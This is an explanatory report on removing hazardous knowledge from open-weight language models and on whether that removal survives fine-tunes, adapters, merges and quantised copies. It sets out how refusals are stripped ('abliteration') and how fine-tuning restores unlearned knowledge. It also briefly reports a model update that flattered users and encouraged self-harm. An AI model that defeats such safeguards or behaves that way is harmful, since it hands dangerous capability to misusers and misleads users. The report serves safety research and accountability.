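# Responsibility for knowledge removal in fine-tunes, merges and adapters built on open-weight models

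## Open-weight models, what people build from them, and ways to remove knowledge

A large language model produces text by passing its input through a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. To set these numbers during training, the developer shows the model some text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Whatever the model learns, whether French grammar, virology or somebody's home address, is stored in the weights in some form. The weights have no index, and nobody has a dependable way to find a single fact in them and delete it.

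An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss are well-known examples. People often call these models "open source", but most of their developers do not release the training data or training code (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

Some developers try to remove hazardous knowledge or private data from a model before they publish it, and announce that they have done so. Other people then retrain the model, extend it, merge it with other models or compress it, and publish the result, which sometimes contains the removed knowledge again. Who is responsible for that depends partly on law and partly on what the developer removed, how they removed it, and what the later builder did to the weights.

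### What changes once the weights are public

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can withdraw a faulty version, but it cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which users download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main model hub (a site where people upload and download models). OpenAI could take down the model's page, but existing copies would remain on users' disks. A corrected version would help only the people who switch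 to it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers cannot guarantee that anyone will, and companies that build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws.

The developer also can no longer see how the model is used. Tse and colleagues treat this as a separate risk, because the developer then cannot spot patterns of abuse or trace a harmful case back to its source.

Companies with closed models use filters to catch dangerous questions and answers, but anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without them. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests puts the safeguard inside the weights but leaves the knowledge in place, and people have become practised at removing the refusals, a process they call abliteration. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models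 under the search word "abliterated". Removing the knowledge itself is attractive mainly because a model that really lacks the details of how to make a pathogen more transmissible needs no filter for them, and tampering can't uncover them.

People still have good reasons to want open weights. An organisation can run the model on its own machines when sensitive data has to stay on the premises, and can adapt it to a language or profession that large developers neglect. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about its model, which is important when the developer says the model lacks certain knowledge.

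### Four kinds of derivative

A derivative is a model, or an add-on to a model, that somebody makes from another model's weights.

The most familiar thing people build from an open-weight model is a fine-tune, which is the model after further training on new data. Fine-tuning works much like the original training but uses far less text, and it can change weights throughout the model. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts so that it drafts in the house style. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of fine-tuning as routine among organisations with internal datasets.

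An adapter achieves a similar effect with less computation. Its maker freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra numbers that act as a correction to them. In the most common design, LoRA, the correction has a compact mathematical form. The maker publishes only the correction, a small file that does nothing until someone loads it onto a base model. Adapters became popular among people who make images. After the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, volunteers built libraries of adapters, many of which give an image a particular artistic style (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025, *Economies of Open Intelligence*).

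A merge combines the weights of two or more models into one model, usually without further training. The simplest merge averages each weight across two fine-tunes of the same base model. A hobbyist might merge a fine-tune that writes good code with one that converses well, hoping to get a model that does both.

A quantised copy stores each weight with fewer bits. At 16 bits each, 7 billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes. At 4 bits, they take up about 3.5 gigabytes and fit on a decent laptop. But the weights have to be rounded, because 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values. The person who makes the copy generally wants the model to behave exactly as before.

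These models are in common use. Longpre and colleagues studied Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 and had annotators describe the 200 most-downloaded models of each week. Among those models, quantised models accounted for 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8% the year before. Models that involved parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes adapters, accounted for 8.8%, and merges for 1.3%. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, and one model can fall into several of these categories. The study also found that three groups which mainly repackage other people's models had over 22% of recent downloads, so many users of open-weight models get them from someone other than the original developer.

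### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that the model no longer shows specified knowledge. The developer needs a forget set of text that represents what the model should lose and a retain set of text that represents what it should keep.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) developed one of the best-known methods for removing knowledge from a model in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Their forget set for biology consisted of papers from PubMed, the medical literature database. They had collected papers on harmless biology for the retain set, but used Wikipedia text instead because the method worked better when the two sets had little in common. Closely related text could reteach the model the removed material.

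The method works on activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes a text. Write M_old(x) for the original model's activations on a text x, and M_new(x) for those of the model under treatment. Training then minimises

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖M_new(x) − (M_old(x) + c·h)‖² over the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖M_new(x) − M_old(x)‖² over the retain set

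The vector h points from expertise towards ignorance. To obtain it, Li and colleagues took the original model's activations on a prompt that calls it a novice at, say, bioterrorism, and subtracted its activations on a prompt that calls it an expert. The number c sets how far to push activations in that direction, and α sets how much weight to give to leaving everything else unchanged. The resulting model handles hazardous text somewhat as a novice would and other text as before. The formula measures whether the activations have moved, not whether the knowledge has gone, and Li and colleagues moved them by changing the weights in only three of the model's layers.

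So the developer needs a separate test, and the usual one is the WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark. It is a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, with 3,668 questions in the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* and 4,157 in the preprint, which is the source of the scores below. Experts wrote the questions to sit close to dangerous knowledge without revealing it, by asking about its precursors, neighbours and components. Every question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. A developer who wants to show successful removal tries to lower the WMDP score to this chance level while keeping scores up on general tests such as MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

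| Score in % | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| MMLU, college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |

Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B are open-weight models with 7 and 34 billion weights. Through knowledge removal, both lost most of the knowledge that WMDP tests but little of their general ability. They also lost introductory virology, which a medical user might well want back.

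If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four options, its score is s = k + (1 − k)/4, where k is the share of answers it knows, so k = (s − 0.25)/0.75. By this rough conversion, Zephyr went from knowing about 54% of the answers to about 6%. But the formula overstates knowledge when a model can guess better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, which the formula would count as knowing 28% of the answers. They therefore dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868, and built a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

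Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive factual knowledge. It is weaker evidence of whether a model could guide somebody through a long project, which multiple-choice questions do not test.

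### Leaving it out from the start

Data filtering removes the material before training. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter with two stages. The first checks every document against a list of telltale terms drawn from the WMDP forget set, and over 90% of documents pass. Documents with two or more of the terms go to a small classifier trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology, and the filter discards those that score above a threshold. The two stages together took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In their strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded everything the list had caught. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and one on all the data.

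Filtering is tested much as unlearning is, with WMDP to check that the targeted knowledge is missing and general benchmarks to check that other abilities remain. A filtered model has no earlier version that learned the removed material, so O'Brien and colleagues compared theirs with an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data. The filtered models scored at about chance level when the answer options were not presented together, and showed no noticeable loss outside biology. Few commercial developers are likely to pay to train a second large model for comparison. O'Brien and colleagues note that several of these developers mention filtering, but none gives precise details of what it removed or how it checked.

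Filtering is also a bigger commitment than unlearning, which takes only a short burst of extra training on a finished model. A developer who filters badly may find out only at the end of a long training run and have to start again. Casper and colleagues report mixed results so far. Filters have sharply reduced knowledge of hazardous biology in some models, but a filter that Wallace and colleagues tried on gpt-oss had little effect.

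Tse and colleagues argue that nobody downstream can reactivate a capability that a filtered model never learned, whereas unlearning has tended to obscure knowledge that is still there. Anyone can still teach a filtered model the missing biology or paste a paper into its prompt, so filtering doesn't guarantee that the capability stays absent, but that person has to supply the knowledge. With an unlearned model, they may only have to uncover it, perhaps by accident. Li and colleagues, who had closed models in mind, reported that when they fine-tuned an unlearned model on cybersecurity text, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. Such a return of knowledge through later training, intended or not, is called relearning.

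### One model and four derivatives

Suppose a developer trains and publishes a model, B. The developer later uses unlearning to remove a body of hazardous biology knowledge from B and publishes the result, U, with a removal claim, which is a statement that named knowledge is absent from a named model under stated tests. Suppose B scores 65% on the WMDP biology questions and U scores 29%. B stays available, because a developer cannot recall a model that is already out. Developers may also have a reason to keep the original available. O'Brien and colleagues published their unfiltered model alongside the filtered ones so that other researchers could compare them.

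Four people or organisations then build on these models.

- A hospital fine-tunes U on its clinical notes, on its own machines, because the notes may not leave the building. It chose U partly for the removal claim.
- A hobbyist trains an adapter for U that makes it write like a Victorian novelist, and uploads the adapter alone.
- Somebody else merges U with a fine-tune of B that is good at programming. One parent has been through unlearning and the other still has all the biology.
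- A fourth person converts U to 4 bits so that it runs on a laptop, and trains nothing.

If a tester finds that one of the four derivatives scores 60% on the same questions and has the knowledge again, whose claim has failed, and who must act? The developer can reply, correctly, that the claim was about U and that U still scores 29%. The hospital can reply that it added no weapons biology and relied on what the developer had published. The hobbyist released a file that contains none of U's weights, the person who made the merge may never have heard of the removal, and the person who made the 4-bit copy did not mean to change anything. Casper and colleagues warn that accountability is harder to settle when a supply chain is long, with many stages of modification and often several jurisdictions. Under the EU AI Act, much also depends on who counts as a model's "provider", roughly whoever places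 it on the market under their own name.

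## What a removal claim says and what it means for it to survive

A developer that claims to have removed knowledge from a model U can say that the claim covers only U. Whether that is a good answer depends on what the developer published. "We have removed hazardous biology from this model" may describe only one file, but a hospital that plans to fine-tune the model may read it as also describing the fine-tuned version.

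### The parts of a claim

A removal claim that other people can check has five parts:

- The checkpoint, which is the exact state of the weights that the developer tested. A file hash identifies it. This is a short string that a program computes from the file, and it changes if anyone alters a single bit.
- The knowledge that the developer says is missing.
- The test, including how testers put the questions and whether the model may reason at length or look things up.
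- The score that counts as absence.
- The modifications that the developer expects the removal to withstand, with a limit on what they may cost.

As a formula, the claim is:

for every m in M with cost(m) ≤ b: |s_T(m(θ)) − c| ≤ e

Here θ is the checkpoint's weights, m(θ) is the weights after a modification m, s_T is the score on test T, and c is the expected score from guessing. In words, for every modification in class M within the resource limit b, the score on T stays within e of chance. T is the formula's only measure of the knowledge, so if T covers the topic badly, the claim is weak however low the score.

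Distance from chance counts in both directions, because a model that scored 3% on questions with four options would have to recognise the right answers to avoid them so reliably. The tolerance e can't be tiny, because a guesser's score varies by luck. O'Brien and colleagues' test without visible options has 1,076 questions, which gives a pure guesser's score a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,076), or about 1.3 percentage points. About one guesser in twenty would score more than 2.6 points away from 25%.

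Whether filtering appears to have removed knowledge can depend on the test. EleutherAI's model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the documentation page published with the model, covers all the models from the filtering study. On a test that never shows the answer options together, the most strictly filtered model scores 24.4%, against 36.3% for the unfiltered model. On the multiple-choice version, the scores are 35.4% and 43.0%. Filtering therefore removed the unfiltered model's entire margin over guessing on the first test, but only about 42% of it on the second. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a developer who published only the lower score would omit information that a careful reader would want.

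Some developers claim only to have reduced a model's knowledge. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data for experimental models at Anthropic. They report that accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, which suggests that about two thirds of the margin over guessing remained.

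Standards other than chance can also be sensible. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi et al., 2026) distinguishes two goals that people often confuse. Output suppression means making the model less likely to produce the unwanted text. Approximate retraining means producing roughly the model that the developer would have got by training on everything except the forget set. Under the second standard, c is the score of a model that never saw the material, which can be above chance if that model makes educated guesses. This seems the better standard for personal data, but it requires either a second model or an estimate of how one would behave. The paper offers an estimate and states that it has no formal guarantees.

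A claim that a model does not know a particular fact is more promising than a claim that it will not behave in a particular way. In studies, filtering toxic text out of training data did not reliably produce models that resisted generating it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude, whereas a specific scientific fact comes from a small number of documents that a filter can catch.

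### How modifications and budgets change the claim

In the weakest version of the claim, M contains only the option of leaving the file unchanged. Adding kinds of modification to M, or raising b, makes the claim stronger. A claim that holds for one class and budget also holds for any subset of that class and any smaller budget, but it may not hold for a larger class or budget.

With no limit on the budget b, the claim is false for every model, because somebody with enough money could replace all the weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning onerous. A developer who says that a model "cannot relearn" something without giving a budget is making a claim that is either false or too vague to check.

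It also matters how the size of an attack is measured. Casper and colleagues list tokens (the word fragments that models read), training steps, computation and effort as possible measures, and an attack can be small by one and large by another. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology proxy text. The computing was cheap, at about 17 hours on two high-end processors, but assembling the text was not. Li and colleagues had put the cost of making the WMDP datasets and tests above $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to collect good material. They add that the relationship between the effort spent on such data and its effect is poorly understood. If somebody shares the dataset, the cost falls sharply for the next attacker.

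No one can test every modification the formula covers. O'Brien and colleagues ran four fine-tuning attacks per model, two that changed all the weights and two that trained LoRA adapters, and they acknowledge that other attacks could recover more knowledge. Such tests are evidence for a removal claim, but a single modification that needs few resources and brings the knowledge back is enough to refute it.

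### Three meanings of "survive"

When people say that a removal survived, they may mean that the claim is still true of the original file. If the claim was true at first, it stays true in this sense, because changing a copy doesn't change the original. They may mean that the knowledge stays removed when people who aren't looking for it modify the model in ordinary ways, such as fine-tuning it on unrelated text or converting it to 4 bits. Or they may mean that the removal resists deliberate attempts to restore the knowledge, including further training on the material that the developer removed.

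Two models in EleutherAI's card show that low test scores at release don't guarantee that a removal will survive fine-tuning. One is the strictly filtered model. The other was trained on all the data and then treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles how the model processes text from the forget set, along with an extra round of training meant to make the treatment harder to undo. Both score 24.4% on the test without visible options. On the multiple-choice test, where a lower score also suggests less knowledge, the treated model scores 27.4% and the filtered model 35.4%. Someone with only these numbers would have no reason to prefer the filtered model. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia text, the treatment quickly stopped working, while the filtered model's scores didn't change. A removal claim about the treated file would still be true of that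 file, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted to build on it.

A model that resists one kind of deliberate attack may still fail under an ordinary modification. Researchers usually attack models by fine-tuning them. Casper and colleagues point out that merging, quantising and pruning (deleting weights) can also impair a model's safety, and that a safeguard that withstands one of these threats may fail against another. A developer who has tested only fine-tuning should therefore leave the other modifications out of M.

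If the developer of U claimed removal for only one file and didn't mention modified versions, none of the four derivatives can refute the claim, although the hospital can fairly complain that it gave them very little information. If the developer had also claimed that the removal persists through fine-tuning on clinical text, a score of 60% from the hospital's model would refute that additional claim.

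The merge is harder to classify. Its maker had no interest in pathogens and wanted a model that was better at programming, so it looks like an ordinary modification, but one of its parent models still had all the biology knowledge. It is better to define "ordinary" by what goes into the derivative than by its maker's intent, and a developer who wants the claim to cover merges should specify which other models may be merged in.

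### Removal and refusal

A model that refuses to answer still has the knowledge, but on some tests it scores the same as a model that lacks it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on questions about biological threats that require long written answers. With its refusals intact, the model scored 0.0, as would a model that knew nothing. Wallace and colleagues then trained it further, with rewards for complying and extra practice in biology and web browsing, and it outscored the human experts on the same test. They attribute the improvement partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to new ability, so it doesn't measure exactly how much the model knew before, but it does show that a score of zero is poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

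People have stripped refusals from open models so quickly and widely that a security company's founder told CBS News every open-weight model has an abliterated version. Stripping a model's refusals doesn't show whether it has lost knowledge. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, a model that never refuses questions about bombs is still little help if it doesn't know how to build one.

Stripping the refusals is a useful first step in testing a removal claim, so M should always include it. The alternative is a test that gives the model no chance to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues don't ask the model to write anything in their test without visible options. They compute the probability it assigns to each possible answer, adjusted for length, and count the question as correct if the right answer scores highest. Their models were also never trained to follow instructions or refuse them.

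Some treatments fall between removal and refusal. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their own models on them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as expected of models that merely lacked the knowledge. Models that had gone through circuit breaking still did badly, even though the abstract contained the answer. Missing knowledge can't explain that, because the task had become reading comprehension. The treatment evidently blocks the whole topic. A developer may want that, but it is a different claim from removal. None of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

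### What developers have claimed

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company filtered harmful content out of the training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with filters it had built for GPT-4o. That claim is about the data, whereas OpenAI's tests of what hostile users could do with the model assessed whether it could reach the "High" level in the company's own risk framework. In biology, a model reaches that level by giving novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats.

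| | gpt-oss, by OpenAI and Wallace and colleagues | Filtered models, by O'Brien and colleagues | The same models, in EleutherAI's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Two named models, with attacks on a near-final version of the larger | Named models | Named models and training steps, no file hash |
| Knowledge | Hazardous biosecurity, among other weapons topics | Biology that WMDP covers | Biology that WMDP covers |
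| Test | Several tests of biological capability | Two versions of WMDP | Two versions of WMDP |
| Threshold | Below "High" risk | Chance as a reference, no fixed tolerance | Scores, no threshold |
| Modifications and budget | Hostile fine-tuning with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing | Up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning | "Resistant to tampering", no budget |
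| Derivatives | Expects others to modify the models and make their own safety decisions | Tests harmless fine-tuning because organisations do it routinely | Invites further training and attacks |

OpenAI's approach to modification is the most thorough of the three. OpenAI simulated an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and OpenAI's own training methods but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Its safety advisory group concluded that the resulting model stayed below "High". Someone who builds on gpt-oss-120b therefore has evidence that even expensive hostile training did not take it past a stated level of danger in August 2025, but no assurance that any particular knowledge is missing. Wallace and colleagues disclose that the developers roughly halved several biology datasets, and that the model's biology scores were still about what they would have expected without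 this change, judging by a similar OpenAI model. They ran the attacks on a slightly different version from the released one, though they describe its capabilities as similar. They did not run them on the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

O'Brien and colleagues come closest to the full formula, but they did not fix a tolerance in advance for the models they attacked, so "substantial resistance" is partly a matter of judgement. Summaries of the work, including their own, also tend to omit the budget. In an announcement by the University of Oxford (2025), Casper, who shares first authorship of the study, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Someone deciding whether to build on the model needs to know that the paper calls 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens "not a very large amount" in absolute terms.

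Most developers supply much less. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of the ten most-downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025. Six mentioned curating data for safety, some in only one to three sentences, and some of the six described safety training rather than filtering. Only OpenAI reported tests after hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues stress that developers may have done work they did not document, but a downstream builder cannot rely on undocumented work.

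### Knowledge taught afresh, and knowledge worked out

Suppose somebody fine-tunes U on a large collection of virology papers, and the result scores 60%. The claim was false if that run falls within M and uses less than b. Otherwise the claim stands, even though the derivative knows some virology. The formula doesn't distinguish between training that uncovered old knowledge and training that supplied new knowledge. That is reasonable for assessing misuse risk, since the derivative is equally capable either way. It is less satisfactory for assigning responsibility, because leaving knowledge in a model is different from putting it there.

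A tester can partly separate the two by training U on the same papers as a comparable model that never had the knowledge. If U reaches 60% after far fewer examples than the other model, much of the knowledge was probably still there. The tester can also fine-tune U on text with no biology in it, so that any biology knowledge that returns can't have come from the new data.

A higher score in a derivative is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove by itself that anyone restored the removed facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained some of their filtered models on deliberately false biology, expecting the scores to fall, but the scores often rose. They suspect that the text made the models better at spotting plausible answers without teaching them any correct ones.

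The other difficult case is a model that never learned a fact but can work it out. According to Casper and colleagues, models are surprisingly able to infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of information, and it remains unclear when harmless training data can add up to a dangerous capability. A filtered model might get a question wrong when it has to answer at once but answer correctly after several pages of reasoning. The developer's statement about the training data would still be true, but whether the removal claim is true would depend on T. The tests by O'Brien and colleagues allow no extended reasoning, so they come close to measuring recall, whereas Wallace and colleagues let gpt-oss reason at its highest setting and, in some tests, search the web.

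Whether a model can work out removed knowledge by reasoning depends on the kind of knowledge. It can't infer a stranger's telephone number from general knowledge, so a developer who removes personal data can aim for a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. A model can partly work out laboratory methods from textbook knowledge, so a developer who removes them should test it with reasoning switched on. The developer should count a correct answer as a failure of the removal claim even if the model worked it out from scratch, because the person asking gets the same help.

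## Whether removal persists in fine-tuned and quantised copies

The hospital that fine-tunes U on its clinical notes and the person who converts U to 4 bits don't want to restore the model's knowledge of weapons biology. They may do so anyway, depending on how the developer removed it and, for the hospital, on what the notes contain. Fine-tuning data may be unrelated to the removed subject, harmless but close to it, or the same material that the developer removed.

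### Why suppressed knowledge can return

Unlearning is a short step at the end of a very long training run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, needed only 800 passages, about 0.4 million tokens, to apply one common method to Zephyr-7B. Such brief training moves the weights only slightly and seems to leave most of the biology knowledge in place but disconnected from the model's output. Later training only has to move the weights back far enough to reconnect that knowledge, rather than teach it again.

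Task vectors offer a way to measure this. A task vector is the difference between a modified model's weights and the weights of the model it came from:

τ_unlearn = θ_U − θ_B

τ_later = θ_F − θ_U

Here θ_B, θ_U and θ_F are the weights of the original model, the unlearned model and the unlearned model after fine-tuning, and the two vectors are the weight changes made by unlearning and by fine-tuning. If the cosine of the angle between them is −1, fine-tuning moves the weights directly back towards the original. If it is 0, fine-tuning moves them at right angles to the removal and does not reverse it. Wang and colleagues measured −0.41 for a model unlearned with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a method that treats the forget set as examples of what the model should not write. One plausible reason fine-tuning partly reverses the removal is that unlearning also damages parts of the model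 used for ordinary text, so almost any further training tends to repair them.

Very little fine-tuning may be enough to undo removal. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Łucki and others in which fine-tuning on just ten examples unrelated to the removed information restored most of it.

### Fine-tuning on unrelated data

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on each of six standard datasets unrelated to hazardous biology until performance on the new task levelled off. The datasets cover school arithmetic (GSM8K), news topics (AGNews), the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), commonsense puzzles about what a word refers to (WinoGrande), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP).

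Besides NPO, they used RMU, a version of Li and colleagues' method that pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a random direction. They then added a penalty of their own to each method and called the result invariant LLM unlearning, or ILU. In simplified notation, ILU minimises

L_unlearn(θ) + λ · (slope of L_D at w = 1)²

L_unlearn is the usual unlearning loss, and L_D is the model's loss on an ordinary fine-tuning dataset D. The dummy multiplier w on the model's output is fixed at 1, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A steep slope means a small change would noticeably improve the model on D, so fine-tuning on D would strongly change the weights. ILU is meant to produce an unlearned model on which this effect is weak.

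D doesn't have to match the hospital's later training data, which matters because the developer can't know what that data will be. Wang and colleagues used only the arithmetic problems as D, and the removal also persisted after fine-tuning on the other five datasets. Using three datasets at once gave no improvement, and using the forget set itself worked less well.

| WMDP biology score for Zephyr-7B, in % | Before further training | Average over six unrelated fine-tunes | After one pass over 60 forget-set samples |
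|---|---|---|---|
| Never unlearned | 64 | 63 | – |
| RMU | 32 | 58 | 64 |
| RMU with ILU | 32 | 35 | 46 |
| NPO | 48 | 53 | 63 |
| NPO with ILU | 44 | 44 | 50 |

Unrelated fine-tuning reversed about four fifths of RMU's removal, and scores were 58% or 59% whichever of the six datasets was used. With ILU, fine-tuning reversed less than a tenth of the removal, and the model still learned the new tasks about as well as the original model did. The middle column averages scores from a quarter of the way through fine-tuning, halfway through and the end, so it may understate how much knowledge had returned by the time a builder would publish the model. NPO looks more durable than RMU partly because it had removed only about half as much.

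The task vectors give some support to the explanation that ILU works by preventing later training from interfering with the removal. Adding ILU to NPO raised the cosine between the unlearning and later fine-tuning directions from −0.41 to 0.09, so the two were nearly at right angles. But Wang and colleagues also treat alignment with the original model's fine-tuning direction as a sign that a removal is being reversed, and ILU did worse than plain NPO by that measure (0.36 against 0.16), so the scores are better evidence for the method than the task vectors are.

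They also tested on MUSE, a benchmark for removing particular texts, which is closer to the case of personal or copyrighted data. The aim was to remove a set of BBC news articles from one model and the Harry Potter books from another. MUSE scores verbatim recall separately from knowledge of the content, and lower scores mean the model retains less of the text. The ranges cover the same six fine-tuning datasets.

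| MUSE score | Original model | NPO | NPO after fine-tuning | NPO with ILU | NPO with ILU after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, verbatim | 58.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 to 57.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 to 2.1 |
| News, knowledge | 63.9 | 40.8 | 44.1 to 65.0 | 47.0 | 44.1 to 50.0 |
| Books, verbatim | 99.8 | 0.0 | 1.4 to 9.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Books, knowledge | 59.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 to 38.0 | 0.0 | 14.4 to 31.5 |

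NPO did worst after fine-tuning on the commonsense puzzles, which brought verbatim recall of the news articles almost back to its original level. ILU prevented this, but it did much less to keep knowledge of the books from returning. After fine-tuning, that score rose from zero to as much as half its original level. This result might satisfy a publisher worried about copied passages, but it should not satisfy someone who wants a model to forget facts about them.

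With ILU, a developer who releases an unlearned model for others to build on can make the removal last through unrelated fine-tuning, using fairly little compute. On Llama-3-8B, unlearning took about 15 minutes with NPO, about two hours with ILU and about five days with TAR, a rival method that simulates later tampering while it unlearns. Averaged over the six fine-tunes, the WMDP biology score rose from 27% to 39% with plain NPO, from 27% to 30% with ILU and from 28% to 30% with TAR.

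Durable removal can also do lasting damage to a model. In the examples Wang and colleagues print, ILU models given the opening of a text on herpes or mRNA vaccines continued with strings of symbols or repeated words, even after fine-tuning. The models with plain RMU or NPO went back to writing fluent medical prose. Wang and colleagues count the gibberish as success because their forget set consists of biology papers, but a hospital would probably consider it a defect.

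### Fine-tuning on related or removed material

Training on the removed subject is a harder test. A single pass over 60 samples from the forget set returned the RMU model to 64%, its score before removal. ILU slowed the return, but its score still rose from 32% to 46%, a poor result after so little training. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which tries to make the removal hold at nearby settings of the weights as well as at the exact one, did better at 40%. Wang and colleagues point out that its designers had this kind of attack in mind.

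McKinney and colleagues included the intermediate case of harmless biology when they tested their own method, K-FADE. It removes knowledge with a few large, carefully chosen steps:

θ_new = θ + η · G⁻¹ · g

The vector g is the direction that most quickly makes the forget set less likely, and η sets the size of the step. The matrix G measures how much the model's output on the retain set changes when its weights change. Multiplying by the inverse of G shrinks the parts of the step that would disturb that output and enlarges the rest. Eight such steps lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 64.3% to 30.1%, about the same as with RMU, while changing its answers to 30,000 everyday instructions roughly half as much as RMU did.

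They then fine-tuned all the weights of the unlearned models on 1,600 texts, in 200 steps of eight. Some runs used Wikipedia articles, others harmless virology and biology papers, and others papers from the forget set. Nearly all of the biology performance came back. Training on Wikipedia alone fully restored it in models unlearned with RMU or ELM, a method that steers a model towards innocuous text. K-FADE best resisted training on Wikipedia but failed against the biology papers, and McKinney and colleagues state that it does not effectively defend open-weight models.

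The results for harmless papers are the most relevant to the hospital. Its notes contain no weapons research, but they are full of infections, drugs and laboratory results, which are much closer to the removed subject than arithmetic is. None of these experiments used clinical notes, so the size of the effect is unknown. A developer who has tested U only after fine-tuning on unrelated data does not know whether the removal will survive the hospital's fine-tuning.

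### Applying the stored update again

McKinney and colleagues found a partial remedy. The developer, or anyone who has both B and U, can save the difference between them and add it to a fine-tuned model:

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + (θ_U − θ_B)

This takes one addition per weight and no training. It lowered the biology score again, even in models that had trained directly on the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE's update than with RMU's or ELM's. It only partly restored the removal, and McKinney and colleagues recommend it mainly to companies that fine-tune models for customers and keep control of the weights.

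A modifier who wants to preserve a removal can also use this method. In the running example, B and U are both public, so the hospital could compute the difference between them, add it as the last step before deployment, and run the WMDP questions again. It would also have to check the model's clinical work, because the formula assumes a fine-tune of B. The hospital started from U, so it would be adding the same update twice. K-FADE also has side effects. A model treated with it produced gibberish when asked how a virus enters a host cell.

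If the developer never released B, the hospital would need the developer to publish the update. But anyone could then subtract the update from U and recover B exactly. So a developer who has kept B private can't give honest modifiers the update without giving everyone the knowledge it was meant to remove. The developer could offer to apply the update for them, but a model fine-tuned on patient notes can contain parts of those notes, which may not leave the hospital.

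The removal is also no more durable in the repaired model than it was in U. If the hospital publishes that model and somebody fine-tunes it, the new builder has to add the update and test again.

### Filtered models under further training

As the previous section reported, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The simplest explanation is that a filtered model has no earlier, more knowledgeable version to return to. The result is stronger than the 200-step tests by McKinney and colleagues, because O'Brien and colleagues used the same settings for harmless text as for their hostile runs of up to 10,000 steps. For a builder whose fine-tuning avoids the removed subject, filtering is the most dependable form of removal tested so far.

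How well removal resists deliberate relearning is harder to judge. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred training steps or fewer were enough to undo earlier safeguards, and that their filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models treated after training. The filtered models resisted best in every test but one, in which the attacker altered activations while the model was answering multiple-choice questions. The adversarial training used 305 million tokens in total, about 0.06% of the 550 billion on which the models had originally trained. This is far below the one third of original training compute at which the European Commission's guidelines start to treat a modifier as a provider.

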